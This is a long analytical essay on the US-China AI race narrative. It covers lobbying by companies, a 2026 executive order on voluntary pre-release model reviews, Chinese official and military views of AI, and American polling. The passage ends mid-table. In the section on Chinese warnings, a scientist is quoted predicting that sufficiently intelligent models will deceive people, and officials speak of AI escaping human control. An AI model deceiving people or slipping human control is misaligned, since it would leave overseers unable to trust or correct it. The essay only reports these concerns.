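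Company witnesses had made a similar argument in the Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) calls it "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Christina Montgomery of IBM, for instance, asked Congress for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, so as not to hinder innovation.

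The campaign has since moved into elections and advertising. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund, Leading the Future, that raised over $100 million. The fund opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A group backed by technology figures also paid influencers to make videos portraying China as a technological threat, according to a WIRED investigation that Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* describes.

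In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes elsewhere that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a US-China race to superintelligence. Few people outside America talk of racing China to superintelligence, but talk of AI competition is common in many countries. CSET's earlier study of articles from 2012 to 2019 found that, outside the United States, people from the French and Russian governments most often used the language of AI competition to urge action.

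The examples show that many people who repeat the race narrative gain from it, but they may still believe it. Transformer acknowledges that some are true believers with legitimate concerns. Their interests also differ, since Anthropic and Nvidia ask for opposite policies on chips. Funders worried about catastrophic risks also played a part. One of them, Open Philanthropy, paid for work at CSET and RAND, both of which appear to have influenced Biden's policy. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder.

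### Counting the headlines

If companies and officials had made the race the normal way to talk about AI, news coverage should reflect it. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources, published from 2012 to 2020. Of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, they counted 1,702 that described its development as a competition. They also found 688 uses of a story about machines taking people's jobs, 670 of one about an economic gold rush, and 480 of one about killer robots.

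Competition was the most common of the four stories, but more than 95% of the articles on AI contained none of them. The competition story's share of articles peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan, then fell and levelled out, and was 1.3% in 2020.

These numbers are a poor guide to the race with China. Imbrie and colleagues searched for words such as "battle", "rivalry" and "arms race" close to a mention of AI, so they also picked up rivalry between companies. The articles mentioned Google more than any other organisation. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, supplied 380 of the 1,702 cases, or more than a fifth. The study also ends before the commission's report, the chip controls and ChatGPT. It is useful mainly as a check on the idea that the press talked about little besides the race in those years.

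In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, Kerry McInerney argues that American coverage of the AI race revives old fears of being overrun or controlled by China. The coverage presents the contest as a clash of civilisations, in which two opposed cultures can hardly cooperate whatever their governments do. It also repeats the stereotype of Asians as technically gifted but devious, which Americans applied to Japan in the 1980s when they feared its car industry. And it treats Chinese people living in the United States as an extension of the Chinese state. McInerney connects this with the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that looked for Chinese spies in American research institutions from 2018 to 2022.

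Coordination needs trust, which a government can gain over time by keeping its promises, but not from people who think its citizens are deceitful by nature. McInerney collected articles through daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023 and read them closely. This is a good way to find such a pattern, but it cannot show how widespread the pattern is or whether it affects policy. Many Americans distrust the Chinese government because of what it has done, which doesn't require any belief about Chinese people or culture. McInerney's criticism applies when writers go from distrusting the government to distrusting the people or their culture.

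### The case for worrying about China

Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, thinks officials in Washington are right to worry about military and economic advantage, since advanced AI will change everything from weapons to medicine. Drexel, who works at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, also sees a moral contest beneath the strategic one, because AI will mediate more and more of what people experience and its makers' values will therefore matter.

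China's conduct gives these worries some basis. Its armed forces openly plan for what they call "intelligentised" warfare. Police in Xinjiang have used facial recognition and data analysis to track Uyghurs and other Muslims. Chinese rules require companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so people in other countries who came to depend on Chinese models might get some censored answers.

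Better drones or cyberattacks could matter in a war over Taiwan even if nobody builds a superintelligence and the Chinese government doesn't want to. Showing that China isn't racing to AGI would therefore rebut the strongest version of the race narrative, but not this more ordinary military concern.

Some evidence also suggests that the concern is sincere. According to Axios reporters, Biden's officials were blunter about China in private than in public, and said they calculated every move to keep it from getting ahead. They were still talking to journalists, so these remarks may also have been meant for an audience. Their policy is stronger evidence, because it cost American chipmakers sales in China.

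People can share Drexel's concerns and still doubt that they justify a race. Worry about Chinese weapons is a reason to keep certain chips from the Chinese military and to protect American laboratories from spies, but not obviously a reason to release American models untested.

### Chip controls and California's safety bill

The October 2022 controls were meant to slow China down, so the race was a reason for the policy, not just an extra argument for something officials wanted for other reasons. The national security commission had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment a year earlier. According to Transformer, WIRED traced the key work to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House's science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the commission. People who held the idea helped carry it from a report into policy, which is fairly good evidence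 of influence.

It is less clear which version of the race influenced them. When the Commerce Department announced the controls, it said that China used the restricted technology to build advanced military systems, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. According to Transformer, worries about AGI were also part of the reason. But it also says that senior officials became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT, which came out after the controls. The belief that the first country to build AGI would dominate permanently may therefore explain the later tightening better than the original decision.

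California's SB 1047 is a weaker case. The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. In 2024, a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

The legislature passed the bill anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main published objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were. Opponents had also complained about the burden on start-ups and on developers who publish their models openly. The China argument may have helped to rally some opponents, but the website shows only that they used it.

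### The order that Trump postponed

The best-documented case is an executive order that Trump refused to sign on 21 May 2026, a few hours before the ceremony. The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security holes in software that the company had limited its release. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve had called in the leaders of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

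Under the draft, companies could let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release, so that officials and selected partners could find and fix weaknesses first. The scheme was voluntary, and the drafters specified that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) call it about as modest a step as the federal government could have proposed.

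Trump gave China as a reason for postponing the AI executive order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) adds that he then talked about jobs and said the order "could have been a blocker". Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar in March but still advised the White House, had called Trump that morning. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) cites a senior White House official and another person who said Sacks told Trump that government reviews would slow innovation and harm the United States in its race with China.

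So somebody put the race argument to the president shortly before he decided, and he repeated it in public afterwards. That is much better evidence than a website. But there were several other reasons he might have backed out:

- Trump "just hates regulation", as one source told Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), and Sacks hated the order too.
- Sacks feared that a later government could make the voluntary reviews compulsory.
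- Industry officials thought 90 days was too long and had asked for 14.
- Several company heads could not come to the ceremony at such short notice. Four people told Cai and colleagues that this was part of the reason for the delay.

Accounts differ on who lobbied Trump. The Washington Post reported last-minute calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk said he had spoken to Trump only after the decision, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Sacks's public comments earlier that month were not mainly about China. He said on his podcast that approvals before release would solve "a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping such models from the public. He also said that "doomers" wanted to build a permanent bureaucracy.

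Industry opinion was also divided. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated they favoured the voluntary reviews. Semafor credits the opponents' success to their appeal to people who wanted faster AI development, including officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice president's office.

Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version with a 30-day window. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* found few other substantive changes. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worked with Bessent and the national cyber director to revive the order, and Trump agreed once he felt enough of the industry accepted the shorter window. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks and an economic adviser had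 pushed for wording that ruled out compulsory licensing. But Frazier and Rozenshtein quote that wording from the leaked May draft, so it can't have been what changed Trump's mind.

China was as much of a rival on 2 June as on 21 May, so fear of losing to it was evidently not enough to rule out reviews altogether, though it may have helped to shorten them. A week later, Sacks said that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. On those figures, a 90-day wait would use up a third to a half of the lead, and a 30-day wait a ninth to a sixth.

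That calculation probably exaggerates the harm. A company can keep training its next model while the government examines the last one. A later release also makes Chinese developers wait longer to train their own models on the new model's answers. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a 90-day delay is a real drawback in a fast-moving race, but they think the security is worth it.

Anyone worried about China also had a reason to support the order, because a model that can find holes in the software of American banks would be as useful to Chinese hackers as to anybody else. Kahn reports that the White House had stopped Anthropic, on national security grounds, from giving more companies access to Mythos. People had used the race to argue against the order, but when Trump finally signed it, a spokesperson said it was "cementing America's continued global dominance", and Anthropic welcomed it as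 a step towards American leadership.

An argument about beating China contributed to the delay, which also helped to hold up talks between the two countries for a short time. According to WIRED, Bessent had been waiting for the administration to settle its domestic policy before exploring a similar framework with China.

By the end of June, a proposed system for vetting models had left some in the industry longing for Biden's rules (PYMNTS, *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*, 2026). Senior officials met almost daily over the summer to discuss possible guardrails (Hindustan Times, *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, 2026). Yet when several company heads called for a slowdown in September, Trump rejected the idea within days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for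 it*, 2026). On 29 September the White House announced a further executive order and an accord with the industry on "super intelligence". Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

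## How Chinese leaders describe AI, its dangers and the United States

China's leaders also want their country to be strong in AI, and they worry about depending on the United States for the means to build it. But they seldom speak of a race that one country wins. They officially describe AI as above all a means of economic development, American controls as an attempt to contain China, and governing AI as a shared task in which China deserves a larger say.

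### Three claims in one account

The 2017 plan that alarmed Washington set China the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In it, the State Council, China's cabinet, declared that AI development "has entered a new stage" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, notes that the State Council also wanted AI to support military command and made integrating civilian and military work on AI one of the plan's six main tasks. The plan owed a good deal to the American example, and foreign analysts noticed how closely it resembled White House documents from 2016.

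Economic uses have since become more prominent. The government launched the AI+ Initiative in its 2024 work report, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2025). The Communist Party's Central Committee later called for advancing it "across the board" under the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). Transformer compares AI+ to Internet+, a 2015 initiative, and says the most urgent purpose of AI+ is to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems.

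China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and Xi used the same three examples in his Shanghai speech in July 2026. A country that gets electricity late still benefits from it, so the comparison doesn't suggest a race with a finish line. But Chinese leaders hope for more from AI than the comparison implies. Arcesati argues in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

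Chinese officials do describe a contest. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the Five-Year Plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one, and thinks it echoes the American AI Action Plan. The drafters write of "fierce international competition" and of storming fortified positions, and they repeatedly call on the country to "accelerate". But their account seems to lack a moment of victory. Graham Webster of Stanford University told Transformer that Americans tell a heroic story in which one laboratory reaches AGI and opens a new era for humanity, and that most Chinese discussion has nothing like it.

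The plan calls for self-reliance in response to American controls, with "unconventional measures", in Euclera's English translation, to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and other technologies. Xi was more diplomatic in Shanghai. He named the United States only once, as the country where scientists first proposed the idea of AI in 1956. But he asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, more openly criticises American policy for focusing on "technological containment".

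The third claim has led to several proposals. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the foreign ministry supported talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. The action plan of July 2025, printed in full in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". A year later, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. According to DW, the countries included Russia, Brazil and Cuba, as well as 12 in Asia and 10 in Africa.

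These claims support one another. If AI is a public good that poor countries need for their development, a country that restricts chip sales is holding back their development, and a body with many poorer members offers a sympathetic audience for that complaint. Xi also offered poorer countries 5,000 places on training courses over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees the new organisation as an attempt to compete with the United States over the rules and to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. She wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that it is working.

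The promises of equality also have limits. Xi said that AI should not erode the uniqueness of different cultures. But Taiwan is building its own language model to avoid depending on Chinese ones, and Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina editor, finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

### What Chinese military writers see in America

Speeches to foreign guests are a poor guide to what Chinese specialists tell one another, so the Lancaster researchers searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. They found 140, published between 1988 and 2022 and written mostly by military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. They reviewed all 140, which total more than 800,000 Chinese characters, and used software to count words and find which ones appeared next to "USA".

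Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. The writers measure China's progress against it and treat it as a model to copy. Even the earliest article, from 1988, urged China to feel "some sense of urgency" about American computer systems that help commanders make decisions.

Few others wrote on the subject until 2015. Interest then grew quickly after three events outside China. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its Third Offset strategy, which Chinese strategists understood as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Later that year the White House published two reports on AI, which many Chinese strategists took as a sign that the United States was making AI a national strategy.

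The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo's military potential. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, argued elsewhere that AI differs from earlier military technologies. He thought an army could catch up in machinery by buying new equipment, and in information systems by improving gradually. With AI, he wrote, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first.

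Hu's view is close to the race narrative. He fears that a country which falls behind will stay behind, much as American officials fear that a Chinese lead would last. But he was writing about command systems and weapons, and he thought his country was behind. The Lancaster study finds that Americans mainly worry about losing the race, while the Chinese articles are about narrowing the gap. Some of the Chinese writers thought their country also trailed Israel and Russia in putting military AI to practical use.

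Li Hao and Du Yanbo dissented in 2022, warning that if the armed forces reformed themselves around a vague idea of AI, the result could be "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The study found few others who urged such caution, which isn't surprising, since people who write articles about military AI tend to believe in it and some work for institutions that would receive the funding.

The word counts are solid evidence that the United States dominates this discussion. The findings about anxiety and admiration depend on the researchers' interpretation of the articles, and the researchers don't report how many articles expressed either. All the articles were public, and none represents the official position of the armed forces. The collection ends in 2022, so it offers little evidence of how Chinese strategists reacted to the chip controls or to ChatGPT.

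The researchers see hope in this copying, because Chinese officers who study American practice so closely might also adopt American safety rules, such as keeping humans in charge of nuclear decisions. That is reasonable, but in the articles the officers mainly copy what promised military strength.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, concludes that Americans constructed almost all of the story of a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote the chapter. A passage in Amadori and colleagues makes the same case more carefully, describing the story as a fiction "in significant regards" and adding that a race needs "at least two competitors trying to win".

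Good evidence supports the part of this argument about who promotes the idea of a race. American companies and officials did so in public for years. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature and found that the idea of an AI cold war comes largely from officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security. Yet Hu's warning shows that Chinese officers had their own reasons to fear falling behind permanently. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim fits talk of superintelligence much better than talk of military AI.

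Chinese leaders' statements don't settle whether China is racing, since a government can race without saying so. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that it isn't. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close and think current methods probably won't be enough to reach it. The leadership has not made AGI a national target, and there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

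They were writing in 2025, before the new Five-Year Plan, in which the government says it will encourage several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, and "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI.

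They disagree partly because the Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on LessWrong, complains that the subject gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Commenters point out that the term has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. One reply is that a five-year plan carries more weight, because officials' promotions usually depend on its priorities. Even so, the plan's verb for AGI is "explore", which is weak in a document full of calls to accelerate.

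Lu thinks China has a path to AGI through computing networks, data and practical uses rather than ever larger models. If he is right, the lack of an American-style project shows that China has a different method, and perhaps less urgency, but not that it lacks the goal.

Computing policy is better evidence than wording of whether China is racing, because training the largest models takes enormous numbers of chips in one place. Transformer reports no concerted government effort to pool China's computing power for this. The Five-Year Plan does provide for a national computing network, but according to Schaefer, in DigiChina's forum on the plan, the network is meant to send work to data centres that would otherwise be idle. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in the same forum that the plan also includes exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters for AI. If the government built those and reserved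 them for one or two developers, the case that China isn't racing would be much weaker.

Funding also suggests that China is less interested in AGI, but it is weaker evidence. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they are pursuing AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The gap could mean that Chinese investors and officials care less about AGI, or that Chinese companies can't buy the chips they want. At a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had "never been the problem", and that the bans on advanced chips were. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power when they have so little of it. Part of the apparent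 lack of interest may therefore come from the chip shortage, and could change if China gets more chips.

Some signs suggest that China may be racing. Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment, about $140 billion, and a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence". They still see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, but they base their judgement that China isn't yet racing on what it says and does in public.

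Chinese company heads want AGI, but they don't agree with Silicon Valley, or with each other, about how to get it. Some prominent Chinese scientists think it will need a body. They include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute for AGI in Beijing. Some of China's best-known voices on superintelligence warn against building it.

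On the public evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the Chinese state has not organised itself to reach superintelligence first. His word "fiction" is harder to defend if it covers the whole contest, because China is plainly competing in chips, robots, military AI and influence abroad. His claim could also become false, since Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold.

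### Chinese warnings about extreme risk

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese warnings about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, published it in July, soon after Xi's speech. MIRI needs China to be a willing partner, because it would be very hard to win support in Washington for a halt without China. The statements are real and sourced, but they are selected, and a collection of Chinese statements about military AI would leave a different impression.

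Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, was the most explicit of the officials. He told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that everybody ignores.

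The scientists go much further than the officials whom MIRI quotes, none of whom mentions extinction or superintelligence. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the Security Council that AI might one day cause human extinction, and he has signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Yao has warned of "existential risks" and predicted that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Both men help to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the government safety institutes in other countries.

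MIRI's summary makes Xi sound more like the scientists than his speech did. MIRI says he warned that AI "could escape human control". Xi actually said that governments must make oversight "precise and effective, and constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". That implies a danger, but he didn't describe it. MIRI also quotes his wish to keep AI "always under human control", but leaves out the next sentence, in which he objects to the overuse of national security. Xi presented safety and his complaint about American policy as parts of the same point.

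In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Arcesati finds some evidence that Xi's concern goes beyond ordinary misuse. Xi distinguished AI's "inherent" risks, which may mean flaws in the models themselves, from secondary ones. He had also warned about future technologies in general at a Politburo meeting in January. But an essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech seemed to define human control more broadly, to include protecting people's judgement and power, which a government can worry about without expecting an AI system to escape its control.

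### Fear of AI, or a wish to hold America back

A country that is behind has a reason to favour restraint even if it isn't much afraid of AI. In the worked model, with a 5% danger of catastrophe when both countries race, each gets −5 from racing and 6 from mutual restraint, so each gains 11 from an agreement. If one country has only a 20% chance of winning, racing is worth −10.7 to it, and its gain from an agreement rises to 16.7. An official in Beijing who thinks AI is fairly safe could therefore propose the same treaty as one who fears extinction.

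Speeches can't show which official is in charge, but actions could, especially costly ones.

| What China might do | More likely if its leaders fear AI itself | More likely if they mainly want to constrain the United States |
|---|---|---|
| With its own best models | Test them for loss of control and delay risky ones | Regulate how people use them and let developers train what they like |
| With open release | Stop releasing dangerous models to anyone | Keep releasing them, or withhold them only from foreigners |
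| In negotiations | Accept inspections of its own data centres | Ask for limits on American computing power and an end to chip controls |
| As it catches up | Go on asking for limits | Lose interest in them |

So far the record is mixed. Xiaomeng Lu, writing for DigiChina, says that China concentrates on the safety of applications and asks fairly little of developers of the underlying models. Schaefer expects that to change, with more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. The Five-Year Plan also calls for research on how AI models reach their answers (interpretability), which would help with safety but is also useful for engineering.

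Xi encouraged open-source AI in the same speech in which he warned about loss of control, even though nobody can take back a model's weights once a company publishes them. Schaefer sees a commercial and political reason to encourage open models, which are popular abroad and could make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Chinese leaders would be unlikely to want the whole world to have a copy of the next model if they expected it to be uncontrollable, but they might think the benefits worth having for now if they expect the danger to come several generations later.

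Media reports suggest that China may soon restrict foreign access to some of its open models. Arcesati cautions that this could reflect worries about alignment or a wish to keep Chinese know-how from leaking. If the government also withheld a model from Chinese users, that would be stronger evidence that it was worried about alignment.

According to Lu, Chinese leaders paid less attention to the safety of such models when China was further behind, and began to stress it as Chinese models approached the frontier. This timing is some evidence against the idea that they want only to restrain a rival, since a country with that aim should have stressed safety most when it was furthest behind. But the timing also fits Lu's other explanation, that Chinese leaders now have foreign audiences to reassure.

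Chinese calls for cooperation on AI probably reflect both sincere concern about its dangers and national self-interest, in proportions that vary from person to person. Yao and Zeng have warned about extreme risks in terms that go well beyond what diplomacy requires. The diplomats who propose new institutions in Shanghai have an obvious interest in China's influence. The mix of motives may matter less to an American negotiator than it seems. Even if China wanted an agreement only because it was behind, it could still keep to one until it caught up, provided each side could check on the other. After that, it would no longer have the same reason to comply.

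### What American pressure changed in China

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan opens with a line about global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Those people have to explain why Chinese companies should slow down while the Americans say they are racing.

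Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, describes a similar problem between the two governments. Once people think of AI as a race, a politician who proposes cooperation seems to be conceding an advantage. Other American decisions made contact harder. The Wire China notes that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, a trade blacklist.

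The remark in Shanghai is one person's opinion, reported second-hand. Chinese officials kept talking about safety afterwards, so the American plan evidently didn't make the subject unacceptable to them. The government released its own action plan on global governance within days, and Xi's warning about loss of control came a year later. The American plan may still have weakened safety advocates in arguments about what Chinese companies should have to do, but outsiders rarely see those arguments.

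American pressure had a clearer effect on the drive for self-reliance. Caixin Global (2025) reports that the export controls spurred Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese chip designers, to step up their work. In DigiChina's forum, Triolo writes that the previous five-year plan, which predates the broad controls of 2022, treated chips and AI as ordinary priorities for modernising industry. The new plan puts much more weight on removing bottlenecks and securing control of critical technologies. Schaefer adds that the chip shortage has made the government keen to waste fewer chips. The plan encourages organisations to move to large cloud services, which use chips more efficiently. The rate of cloud use is about 28% in China and roughly 60% in the United States, a gap she attributes to state-owned companies and government agencies that have long kept their computing on their own premises.

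This comparison can't isolate the effect of the controls, because ChatGPT also appeared between the two plans and would have pushed AI up the list anyway. China had wanted technological independence for decades. The controls probably made that existing policy more urgent, and they gave its supporters an argument that was hard to rebut.

In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a guest article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná describes the rivalry as a security dilemma. American restrictions strengthen China's push for self-reliance, he writes, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs tighter restrictions. This account suits a state publication because it makes China's build-up look like a reaction.

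The Chinese scholar Qi Haotian, writing about military AI in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, says that the rivalry is "not simply" a security dilemma, because each country wants more than to preserve the status quo and hopes that AI will change the balance in its favour. If Qi is right, the two governments could convince each other that they fear losing control of AI and still keep competing for the advantage.

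## What Americans want when leading and safety conflict

Most Americans tell pollsters that they care whether their country leads in AI. Most also want strict safety rules, and in several polls they choose caution even when pollsters suggest that China might benefit. The two findings conflict only if people who want the country to lead would give up safety for it, and pollsters who ask about leadership rarely mention what the country might have to give up.

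### How many Americans want to lead

In spring 2025, RAND asked a representative sample of 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI development and use, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% gave a 6 or higher and 37% gave a 10. When RAND asked how concerned they would be if China became the world leader, 72% again gave a 6 or higher and 38% gave a 10.

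Americans seemed much less keen on leading in AI in June 2026, when Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults. In that survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States "to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows that another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important.

Most of this gap comes from the cutoff each organisation used to decide who counted as thinking leadership important. Pew's figure would have been 77% if it had included everyone who thought leadership at least somewhat important, and RAND's would have been about 45% if it had included only people who gave a 9 or a 10. Some of the gap could reflect a real change in opinion, because Americans became less enthusiastic about AI between the two surveys. In polls by Napolitan News Service (2026), the share of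 voters who thought programs like ChatGPT were good for America fell from 48% in July 2025 to 39% in March 2026.

Views also differed widely by party and age. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The age gap was wider, with 56% of people aged 65 and over giving those answers, compared with 26% of those under 30.

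When the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults about several goals for AI policy in September 2026, competing with China came near the bottom. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about human control, but not about competition with other countries (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). RAND concludes that Americans appear to agree that winning the AI race "should be a top national priority", but that doesn't follow from its survey, in which people rated leadership without comparing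 it to anything else.

A poll for the Human Artistry Campaign produced a similar ranking. Jones (2026) reports in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that safety guardrails and copyright protection were both more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, has an obvious interest in that result because the actors, musicians and writers it includes could lose work to AI. The ranking also compares the popularity of separate opinions, so it can't show which one people would give up if they had to choose.

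### What familiarity with AI can explain

In RAND's survey, people who rated themselves as more familiar with AI applications, such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars, thought American leadership in AI was more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age. But they were hardly more worried than others about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that many Americans want their country to lead because they see opportunities in AI, while their worry about China comes from "broader competitive perspectives" on the country and has little to do with AI itself.

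If that is right, the wish to lead and the fear of China have different sources, and a politician could appeal to one without the other. But the evidence is thin. People who know AI well may value leadership because they see opportunities, or because they think AI will be powerful in war. Enthusiasts may also be quicker to call themselves familiar with AI.

The second half of the inference doesn't follow either. A person who knows little about AI can still fear Chinese AI in particular, perhaps because AI is unfamiliar. Familiarity could also make AI seem less alarming and China's progress more impressive, leaving the average level of worry unchanged. RAND could have tested its explanation by asking the same people how they would feel if China led in batteries or medicine. If they were just as worried, the cause would probably be China rather than AI.

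The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports on a July 2025 survey of 2,148 adults. In it, 58% considered keeping America's edge in technology a very important goal, while only 39% said the same about limiting China's global influence. Republicans and Democrats were 27 points apart on China's influence but only 11 on technology. Many Americans therefore seem to want a technological lead without much desire to limit China's influence, which gives some indirect support to the first half of RAND's account.

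The second half looks less well supported. In the same Chicago Council survey, 50% considered China's rise a critical threat, well below the 72% who told RAND that a Chinese lead in AI would concern them. The comparison is rough because the two questions use different scales, but it suggests that AI adds to people's general worries about China.

### Choosing between speed and caution

Several pollsters have made Americans choose between leading in AI and safety. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, questioned 1,040 Americans in June 2024 and shared the results with TIME. It also questioned 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, which a Democratic and a Republican firm ran together. Napolitan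 News Service paid for an online survey of 1,000 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 people by the polling firm Change Research. The newest results come from *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a national poll of adults.

| Poll | Cautious answer | Other answer | Result |
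|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 (TIME) | "Taking a careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI" | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose caution |
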